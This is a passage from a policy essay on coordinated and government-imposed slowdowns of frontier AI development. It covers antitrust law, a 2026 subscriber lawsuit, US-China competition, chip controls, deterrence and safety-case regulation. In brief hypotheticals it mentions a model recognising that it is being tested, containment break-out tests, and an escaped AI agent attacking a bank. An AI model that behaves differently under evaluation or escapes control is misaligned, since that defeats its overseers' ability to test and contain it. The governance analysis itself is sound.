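| Share safety findings and reports of incidents | Low | It resembles the sharing of cyber threats, which the antitrust agencies accepted in 2014 |
| Agree on common tests | Low to moderate | The rule of reason usually applies, but a test can shut out a competitor |
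| Use the same outside evaluator | Low to high | It depends on whether one company's result obliges another to stop |
| Agree on release dates | High | Customers get products later than competition would have supplied them |
| Agree on limits to capability or computing power | High | The companies restrict development directly |

The evaluator's case is the least obvious. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which every developer pauses related work when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The legal risk is small if developers pause only because of public pressure, but considerable if they sign a contract with each other to do so. Each developer could instead sign with the same auditor and promise to pause when it reports a failure at any of them. One company's failure would still hold back another's products, but an independent auditor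 and fixed tests would give the companies a respectable argument for being judged under the rule of reason. METR's arrangement with Anthropic avoids the problem because Anthropic has not promised its rivals anything.

The low-risk forms can also do harm. aicentral points out in *The “Safety” Cartel* that a developer that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model clears it. Companies that share safety findings may accidentally reveal release dates or training plans, which rivals could use to coordinate without signing anything.

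Felstead applies the same reasoning to the promise in OpenAI's Charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and assist it. OpenAI could legally decide on its own to stop competing. But it could hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent, and the two companies would then have agreed that one of them should leave the market. Keeping the best-known promise to end the race might therefore have been illegal.

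### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for a slower pace, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's xAI) in a federal court in California. They hope to represent paying subscribers across the country. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), they claim that the companies largely reached an agreement to slow down on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly backed the essay. They trace the plan to the employees' statement in July, and argue that slower progress makes a subscription worth less.

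The plaintiffs object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", not to a company that decides by itself to slow down for safety. In a passage quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, they argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", which is roughly what the Supreme Court told the engineers.

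Subscribers may struggle to prove that there was an agreement, because none of the public replies to Amodei promised to slow down. They may also struggle to prove a loss. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that in a separate case this year, a federal judge dismissed consumers' claims that Google's deals to be the default search engine had held back innovation, because the consumers had no evidence that better search would otherwise have been available. The AI companies released several new models that autumn, so subscribers would have to show that they would otherwise have had even better ones. The loss would be easier to prove if the companies had slowed down together.

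So far the court has dealt with a side issue. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration, and the plaintiffs opposed this on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to let it separate, according to a 16 November report (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The ruling doesn't settle whether the companies agreed on anything or whether such an agreement would be illegal.

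Even a weak antitrust suit can make companies cautious, because a plaintiff who wins normally receives three times what they lost. If, hypothetically, 20 million subscribers had each lost $5 a month for a year, the companies would owe $3.6 billion. The Justice Department can also bring criminal charges under section 1, though it has shown no sign of doing so here.

### The request for an exemption

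Amodei anticipated this difficulty in his September essay, which asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed federal safety requirements but replied that OpenAI did not "need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation" to begin, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Altman is probably right about tests and evaluators. But Amodei also suggested limits on training compute and on using AI to improve AI, and the companies would need an exemption or legislation to agree on those.

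The administration's first response was discouraging. On 15 September the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, speaking for himself, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, as The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reported. He called this "moat-digging", a version of the charge that safety rules protect the leading companies. Two days later Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming. He offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern and said that nobody had asked for a meeting, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. His department was considering whether to update its guidance on sharing information about cyber threats to cover AI.

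By 7 October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Earlier that year, senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). But Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to exempt the most powerful companies in history.

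Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under President Biden, thinks AI companies "do not need to coordinate in order to deliver safe and secure products". That is a fair point about faults that customers can notice, but not about the shared catastrophe in the race models. The better argument against a broad exemption is that outsiders would find it hard to tell a slowdown for safety from one for profit, since both would mean later releases and smaller computing bills.

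### Legal routes to a slowdown

Companies that want to cooperate have several possible sources of protection, and most of them cover research better than restraint.

| Route | Who must act | Would it protect an agreed slowdown? | Can customers still sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory exemption | Congress | Only if the text covers one | Not over what it covers |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | The companies | No | Yes, but often for less |
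| Business review letter | The Justice Department | Only from the department itself, and only for now | Yes |
| Government-imposed rule | Congress, or a regulator with the power | The companies would not need to agree | Not over obeying it |

An exemption from competition law would give the strongest protection, but a narrow one might not cover an agreement to slow down. Felstead quotes a draft by the Law Reform Institute that would allow companies to exchange "information or assistance" to prevent, investigate or mitigate a risk from a frontier model. That would cover a warning about a dangerous model, but it isn't clear that it would cover a promise to stop training one.

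Congress passed the National Cooperative Research and Production Act to encourage joint research. Under the Act, courts must judge qualifying ventures by the rule of reason, and ventures that notify the government are liable only for actual damages instead of triple damages. Developers could probably use the Act to design tests together. But it excludes agreements that restrict the supply of a product and, in most cases, those that restrict a member's other research. Felstead suggests amending it to permit pauses that are transparent, limited in time and open to review. The amendment would also have to say that safety counts as a benefit, because otherwise a pause would be judged by the rule of reason and fail for the same reason as the engineers' code.

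In a business review letter, the Justice Department tells companies whether it presently intends to challenge a plan. It can change its mind later, and the letter does not bind the states or private plaintiffs, though a judge may find it persuasive. The department can also decline to say, which might leave a company more worried than before it asked. General guidance has similar limits, and there is less of it for now. The department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026, according to Winston & Strawn's *FTC And DOJ Request Public Comments* (2026). The old guidelines offered a safe zone to companies with a combined market share of 20% or less. Anthropic and OpenAI dominate sales to American businesses, so their combined share would have been far too high to qualify.

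Informal approval from the White House would not shield an agreement to slow down from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had propped up petrol prices argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court said this approval gave no immunity, because Congress had specified how companies could get it. The Accord's signatories are fairly safe because it sets no limit on speed. If they added one at a later meeting, Trump's signature would not protect them. Felstead mentions a more formal option, the Defense Production Act, which provides an antitrust defence for voluntary agreements that the president approves for national defence. Trump seems unlikely to use it, given his response to Amodei's essay.

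A rule imposed by the government avoids the competition-law problem, because a company that obeys a law has not conspired with anyone. The subscribers suing the developers accept that rivals may lobby for such a rule together. The rule would still have to limit the speed of development to have the same effect as a pacing agreement. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, would require developers to report incidents, plan for severe risks and submit to outside verification. A developer could meet all of these requirements without slowing down.

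Most antitrust specialists polled for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (17 November 2026) opposed a formal exemption, and many wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned of a "long history" of industries that set anticompetitive standards and called them safety measures. Another cited the engineers' case to argue that agencies should not weigh safety against competition at all. A third thought the best policy was to regulate frontier AI directly. At least one would accept an exemption or guidance for explicit coordination, fearing a slippery slope without it. The poll is useful for its arguments, but it is a poor measure of professional opinion because the Chamber is a business lobby and printed the answers without names.

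### European law

European law is written more strictly but applied somewhat more flexibly. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty expressly prohibits agreements that "limit or control" technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. That cartel slowed down pollution controls, which is a reason to read any agreement between AI developers closely.

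But the article allows restrictive agreements that bring technical or economic progress, pass a fair share of the benefit to consumers, restrict no more than necessary and leave some competition. In 1999 the Commission used this exception to let washing machine makers agree to stop selling their least efficient models, partly because of the benefit to the environment. AI developers could similarly argue that a safer pace benefits the public. This would be harder to prove than the benefit of better washing machines, because the Commission could estimate how much electricity those would save.

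## Does competition with China rule out a slowdown?

An American law could make OpenAI, Anthropic and Google slow down together without creating problems under competition law, but it couldn't bind DeepSeek. American developers would then lose ground to Chinese ones, and many people in the US government and the AI industry think this rules out a slowdown.

Opponents of a slowdown argue that Chinese developers are close behind and would not stop if the Americans did. After some months the most capable models would be Chinese, so the dangers would arrive anyway, and the United States would have less say over them. Other countries would build on Chinese models and accept whatever safety standards came with them. If advanced AI also brings military superiority, an authoritarian state could then impose its will on everyone else. Someone can believe this and still think that AI is extremely dangerous.

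Trump holds this view, and so do several of the people who build and fund AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his promise that "we are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so", and Zuckerberg's call in August for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes Marc Andreessen's 2023 claim that "the single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance", and notes that Altman and Amodei have also said that democracies need to build AGI before authoritarian states do.

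The argument can serve a company's own interests. OpenAI has used it against rules on copyrighted training material, which have little to do with safety. But the worry about Chinese developers' safety standards has some basis. The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 index gave Anthropic a C+ and gave two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, an F. The institute cautioned that it was grading voluntary policies and disclosure, which matter less in China because the state regulates AI directly.

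### How long is the American lead?

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. For example, DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI previewed o1, a similar reasoning model.

The estimate is now most of a year old, and it compares released models. Anthropic kept Mythos to itself for four months, so the true American lead may be longer than the public one. The lead may also be shorter than tests suggest if American security is poor, because a rival that can steal a model needs only the skill and the chips to run it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which a company at the top level could keep out the best-resourced government hackers. AI companies generally reach level 2 or 3. Some Chinese developers may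 also have shortened the gap by "distillation", which means training their own models on the answers of someone else's.

When Bessent said that the Chinese are "probably many years behind", he was talking about their attempt to make their own AI chips. A country can be years behind in chips but only months behind in models, because its developers can buy or rent foreign chips, make up for worse chips by using more of them, and copy published methods.

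### How well do the chip controls work?

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China in order to slow its developers down. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, the Trump administration loosened the rules to let the company sell its H200, a second-tier chip, to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The Pentagon now lists both companies as Chinese military companies.

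None of those chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. Bessent attributes the weak demand to Chinese efforts to replace American chips. The approvals seem to have helped Chinese developers little so far. The approvals still weaken the government's case, because an administration that thought every month of the lead was vital would be unlikely to have approved them.

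A larger loophole let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in other countries' data centres until the Commerce Department issued a rule against it on 16 November. The rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies with American headquarters, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

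Enforcement has also been slow. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and large Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department did not put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist until 23 November 2026, though a spokesman said it had followed proper procedure. Members of both parties in Congress now want to write stricter controls into the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. Trump, however, has suggested selling China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once better ones exist.

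### How much delay could the lead pay for?

Suppose American developers are *L* months ahead of Chinese developers and both now improve at the same speed. If the American developers slow to a fraction *g* of that speed and the Chinese developers don't, the gap shrinks by 1 − *g* months every month, so the lead lasts *L* / (1 − *g*) months.

| American lead | Lasts, if the Americans stop | At half speed | At three-quarter speed | Total delay |
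|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months | 16 months | 4 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 14 months | 28 months | 7 months |
| 14 months | 14 months | 28 months | 56 months | 14 months |

If the Americans slow down until their lead is gone, the total delay equals the lead, no matter how they spread the slowdown. At half speed, a seven-month lead lasts 14 months. They make seven months' progress in that time, so they end up seven months behind where they would have been.

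Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. An average lead is too short for that, and even the longest lead that Epoch measured would barely cover one year. A seven-month lead would easily leave time for smaller measures. Anthropic's six-week delay would use up a fifth of it if every American developer did the same. If Amodei's proposed wait before using a new model in AI research delayed the next model by its full length, seven months would cover three waits of 60 days or two of 90. The actual delay would be shorter, because other research would continue during the wait. But a government that wanted to stay three months ahead could use only four of the seven months.

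American developers could slow down without losing their lead if they are moving faster than Chinese ones. If all of them had doubled their speed in a year, as METR thinks Anthropic has, and the Chinese developers had not, the Americans could return to their old pace and keep their lead indefinitely. If they were only 1.4 times as fast as the Chinese, they could still slow down by more than a quarter without losing ground. But METR has not had the same access to a Chinese developer, so the assumption that the Americans are faster may be wishful thinking.

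Chip controls also affect how much American developers could slow down without losing their lead. If stricter enforcement cut Chinese developers' speed by a quarter, Americans with a seven-month lead could pause for more than nine months before China caught up, or work at three-quarter speed and never lose their lead. This gives people who want a slowdown a reason to support the controls, but the controls also anger the Chinese government, which would need to agree to a longer slowdown.

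Catching up is also easier than going further. A follower can copy the leader's methods and train on the answers of the leader's models, but it loses that help once it catches up. Suppose American developers had a seven-month lead and stopped for a year. Chinese developers would catch up after seven months. If they then advanced at half their former speed, they would finish the year two and a half months ahead instead of five.

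### Is China in the same race?

These calculations all assume that Chinese developers would continue at full speed. *Against racing to AGI* cites a 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that neither Chinese rhetoric nor the public evidence on investment showed that China was pursuing a race to AGI. The paper also points out that governments were then spending relatively little on frontier models, that researchers still moved between countries, and that many developers published their best models for anyone to use. It argues that none of this would be expected in a real race. A year later, Rendall and colleagues still thought that China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence, but this is hardly an independent opinion, since two of the three also wrote *Against racing to AGI*.

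The London think tank Chatham House disagrees. It describes AGI or superintelligence as the key goal of the competition between the two countries, because the winner might gain an advantage the loser could never match. It reports that China's investment in AI was due to grow by 48% in 2025, to $98 billion. Private investment in the United States reached $110 billion, though the two figures don't measure quite the same thing.

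Part of this disagreement may come from treating a country as one actor. The Chinese government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about getting factories, hospitals and offices to use AI, but the next month Alibaba's chief executive said his company's eventual aim was artificial superintelligence. China's president, Xi Jinping, publicly favours sharing AI. He said in a July speech that it "should not be a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), and he has proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of large emerging economies. Releasing open models is a sensible policy for a country that is behind, so it is weak evidence of what China would do if it were ahead.

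China's ultimate aim matters less to the American argument than it seems. A Chinese company that only wants to sell good software will keep improving its models, and could overtake a rival that had stopped without ever trying to win a race. China's aims matter more for whether it would agree to a limit. A government that mainly wants AI in its factories would give up less by accepting one than a government that expects AGI to decide who rules the world.

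### Why racing might be a bad bet for the winner

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is against a country's own interest, even if AGI is possible soon. By racing they mean acting mainly to reach AGI first. People who favour racing usually assume that AGI would give its owner a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough superiority to dominate every other country. The paper starts from the payoffs that this view implies and changes them in three steps. Each figure is one country's payoff, and the game is symmetrical.

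| | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing makes catastrophe likelier | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation brings its own benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The case for racing treats the competition as a Prisoner's Dilemma. The change in the second row reflects several dangers. Only one of them would disappear if engineers learned to make AI do what its makers intend. A government could use perfectly obedient AI to seize power, or a frightened rival could start a war to prevent that. A series of disruptions could weaken institutions until they collapsed, and people could gradually hand over decisions until they no longer controlled anything important. Many of the remedies are political and take time, and a race leaves less time for them. Racing also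 makes safety tests less useful, because a developer gains little from learning that a model is dangerous if competition keeps the developer from stopping.

The second row is still a Prisoner's Dilemma. The third row allows that a country may need to be far ahead, not just one model ahead, before it can dominate others. A rival that expected to be dominated could steal the model or attack the data centre. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing then no longer beats holding back in every case. That is true, but a country that races still never does worse than one that holds back, and it does better if its rival races.

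Only the last change turns the dilemma into an assurance game. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. But the numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes. If joint restraint were worth 3.1 instead of 5, the ranking would be the same, but the country would have to be 91% sure that its rival would hold back. The case against racing therefore depends heavily on how much better joint restraint is than being ahead alone. A government that thinks the danger is a hoax, as Trump has called it, will think the first row describes its situation and won't be persuaded by the others.

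An obvious reply is that China may race whatever the United States does. Most of the danger would then exist anyway, and in every row a country that holds back alone gets the worst result. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if it were certain that its rival would race. They answer that no rival is certain to race, and that one country's racing persuades others that they must too. This is a good reason not to start a race, but it is less reassuring to a country that believes its rival has already started. By May 2026 the White House was accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" attempts to steal American technology, and China had blocked Meta from buying a Chinese-founded maker of AI agents, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

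### Holding each other back by threat

A country that can't trust its rival to hold back could threaten to stop that rival. Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) and called it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. They expect great powers to oppose any rival's attempt to build superintelligence, first with covert sabotage, then with open cyberattacks, and as a last resort with missile strikes on data centres. They argue that no state would try, because every state knows this would happen.

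The threat makes the payoff from racing alone unattractive, so it can work without trust or a signed agreement, but each side must be able to see roughly what the other is building.

The main objection is that the threat could lead to war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect large AI projects to become much harder to hack and sabotage, partly because AI will help to defend them. If so, a government could carry out the threat only with missiles, and it might fire them at a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training a dangerous model there. Both sides also have to understand the threat in advance, since it can't deter a leader who has never taken it seriously. And it would work only for a while, because better chips and methods will eventually let a country train powerful models without a large data centre to attack.

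They don't reject the idea outright. A race also raises the risk of nuclear war, and they can't say which risk is greater. A few years of deterrence could give governments time to negotiate something safer, unless the threats damaged relations too badly for talks.

### What would inspectors have to see?

A mutual limit on AI development would have to cover chips, the data centres that house them and the large training runs that use them. An inspector can count the missiles that a treaty limits. The chips and buildings used for AI are also visible, but the model is a file that anyone with access can copy.

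| | What outsiders can check today | What they mostly can't |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Export licences and sales records | Smuggled chips and the output of Chinese factories |
| Data centres | Large sites, from satellite images and power supplies | Small sites and chips rented under another name |
| Training runs | What the developer chooses to report | Whether chips are training a model or serving customers |
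| Methods and copies | Published research | Secret improvements and stolen models |

Some of the gaps are getting smaller. Nvidia has begun to require some overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips are, and a treaty could build on that kind of check. Researchers are also trying to design tests that would reveal whether a developer had kept to a limit but would not expose the developer's secrets. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe designing such tests as a central unsolved problem.

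Imperfect checks could still be useful. Suppose two countries ban a training run that would take 100,000 chips 100 days, and one of them hides 10,000 chips. Its secret run would take 1,000 days. However, Epoch AI estimates that better methods have halved the computation needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a country that waited two years before starting would need an eighth of the computation and could finish in another 125 days, or 855 days in all. Inspectors who missed a tenth of the chips would still delay the cheat by about two years, much longer than the American lead would last in a pause. If they missed half of the chips, the run would take only 200 days.

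The political obstacles may be larger than the technical ones. According to Chatham House, China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential models and training processes, and the United States sees no reason to bind its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home. Chatham House expects serious international rules to come only after a crisis, when governments have more to lose from doing nothing than from cooperating. China could more easily accept checks on chips and buildings than checks on models, but cheating would be easier.

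### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In 2024 Xi and Joe Biden, then the American president, agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but little else followed until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Both governments then said they would start an official dialogue on AI. Bessent mentioned a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state groups. Delegations discussed AI again shortly before Xi came to Washington in September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called these exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive.

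At the September summit, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House said the talks would begin by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In the American account, Trump and Xi also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording" (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*).

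The channel was still mostly a plan. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the White House had not said when it would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would disclose. On 17 November it was still unclear who would staff it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

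Bessent had more ambitious plans for the talks. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported on 10 November that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. He also said that the leaders' next meeting would take the dialogue further. Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not start major military action by itself. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported a vaguer statement by Xi that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written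 statement from the talks included the military agreement.

It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. The leaders' conversation might count, but reports of it mention no session on testing models or on the incident channel. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described AI chips and export controls as still in dispute.

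Neither government has proposed a limit on the speed of development. On the day he met Xi, Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. An incident channel could still prevent some accidents. If an escaped AI agent attacked a Chinese bank, an American official could use the channel to explain that nobody had ordered the attack, before China mistook it for sabotage.

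## What could governments do to make time?

A government can regulate the developers on its own soil without China's consent. It can limit how fast they build, require them to get permission or report what they do, and make them pay for harm. It can also reduce the number of developers, build its own AI, or order a halt in an emergency. In the race models, the problem comes from what a developer gains by hurrying, and these policies differ greatly in how much of that gain they remove. They also need different staff and measurements, and some would take years to set up.

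### A limit on computing power or research

Governments could act on the race most directly by limiting its speed. If no developer may exceed a set cap on the computation used to train a model, none can get ahead by using more. Such a cap, shared by all developers, lengthened Gan's takeoff period from 18 months to 69. The closest bill in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules exist and permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

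Computation is fairly easy to measure, because developers already count it to find out which laws cover them, and large training runs need large data centres. A legal limit on it could therefore take effect within months, but would soon be out of date. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given performance every eight months, as Epoch AI estimates, a regulator who wanted to hold capability steady would have to cut the limit by almost two thirds every year.

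A limit on research would be harder to evade through better methods but also harder to enforce. Amodei has proposed a mild version, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build its successor. To enforce it, a regulator would need people inside the company to check which model each research team was using and whether work the company called safety research really was. Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI thinks the wait is too short and that nothing in Amodei's proposals would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

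A limit can also backfire if it restricts the wrong thing. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn in which restricting firms' resources doesn't always help. In the model, when there are few firms, giving each of them more resources can make the race safer, because they can then do more safety work while still racing.

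A made-up example, simpler than the economists' model, shows how this can happen. Two firms each have 5 units of computing power. If a firm puts *x* units into speed and its rival puts in *x*′, the firm wins with probability *x* / (*x* + *x*′). If it puts *y* units into safety, its AI works with probability *y* / (*y* + 1) and otherwise causes a disaster. A firm gets nothing unless it wins and its AI works.

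| | Each firm's spending on speed | On safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 3 | 2 | 33% |
| Government cuts each firm to 2 units | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Government limits only speed, to 1 unit | 1 | 4 | 20% |

After the cut in the second row, each firm devotes a larger share of its computing power to safety but has less safety in total. The third row assumes that firms use the computing power they can't put into speed for safety, but they might prefer to sell it to customers. The example also leaves out the benefit of a later arrival, which is the main reason for wanting a limit. Still, it suggests that a law should restrict training runs rather than the number of chips a developer may own.

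### Permission before the next step

A safety case is a documented argument, open to outside review, that a system is safe enough for a stated step. Under a permission rule, a developer cannot take the step until a regulator accepts the argument. Britain regulates offshore oil this way. After a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in July 1988, the government made operators submit a safety case for each installation. The rule took effect in 1993, and operators of existing platforms had until late 1995 to comply.

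Requiring developers to get permission makes rushing less profitable, because a developer that cuts its tests short may fail its review and fall behind its competitors. Developers still gain by reaching the review quickly, so some racing continues before the review.

Several proposals in Washington would give the government power to block AI models. In his November essay, Amodei asked for mandatory risk assessments before a developer trains an advanced model or uses it internally, and for independent tests with government authority to block a model. Two months earlier, Senate negotiators had discussed a power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Representative Pramila Jayapal's plan goes furthest. An AI company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, renewed every ten years, and high-risk systems would need federal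 approval before release. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the plan is a framework rather than a bill and does not define "AI company".

The bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would give the Department of Energy 90 days to start a mandatory testing programme. Companies that refused to take part would be fined at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) says the programme is meant to give Congress "empirical data, lessons, and insights" for later oversight. Within 360 days the department would have to recommend a permanent system, which could include licensing. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*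 welcomes the inclusion of even nationalisation among the options. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to stop superintelligence from being built at all.

A hypothetical example shows how time would be spent under a safety-case law. A developer plans to train a model from 1 March to 1 July 2029, test it for a month and release it on 1 August. The developer must have one safety case accepted before training and another before using the model internally or releasing it.

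| Date | What happens | Months behind plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2029 | The developer files its case for training | 0 |
| 1 March | The regulator doubts that the training environment could contain the model, and asks for a break-out test | 0 |
| 1 April | The environment passes, the regulator agrees and training starts | 1 |
| 1 August | Training ends and outside evaluators start their tests | 1 |
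| 1 October | The tests take two months instead of one, and the developer files its case for use and release | 2 |
| 1 December | The regulator rejects one argument, because the model may have recognised that it was in a test | 4 |
| 1 January 2030 | The developer submits results from better-disguised tests | 5 |
| 1 February | The regulator accepts the case and the developer releases the model | 6 |

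The break-out test, the longer outside tests and the disguised tests produce new evidence during three of the six months. The regulator spends the other three months reading. A larger staff could shorten the reading but would do little to speed up the tests.

The law's effect on the race depends on whether the developer can use the new model while it waits for approval. If it can start using the model in August to build the next one, every release comes six months late, but models keep improving as fast as before. With time horizons doubling every four months, the best public model would have a horizon about a third as long as without the law, and the gap would not widen. If the developer has to wait for approval before using the model, and the next model depends on it, each generation could take 11 months instead of five. A law that covered only releases would give schools and hospitals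 more time but would hardly slow the race inside the companies.

Such a regulator would not have to be large. If six developers each filed three applications a year, and each application occupied 20 specialists for three months, the regulator would need 90 of them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, could be its core. A draft law of June 2026 would have given CAISI $100 million a year for three years and let it pay experts above the normal federal scale, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. The annual $100 million is about what Anthropic owes its computing suppliers for half a day.

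Hiring would be harder than finding the money. Anthropic's employees held an average of about $44 million each in shares when it listed, though the largest holdings raise the average. CAISI also lacked formal authorisation from Congress, as FedScoop reported in June in *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

A permission system fails if the regulator cannot judge the arguments it receives. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. According to Common Dreams, they fear that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly criticizes OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law because its risk evaluations and outside audits rely on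 methods that do not yet exist.

A safety case has one advantage over a fixed set of tests, because the developer has to persuade the regulator that a model is safe, and not knowing whether it is safe counts against approving it. But a regulator that applied this standard strictly might have to refuse every frontier model for years. With a trillion-dollar company waiting for a decision and the president talking about beating China, the regulator would be more likely to accept whatever evidence developers could already supply.

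### Disclosure and audits

Existing American laws on frontier developers mostly require them to report. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which has applied since 1 January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and must normally send the state a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Every covered developer must publish a report with each new model. It must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation.

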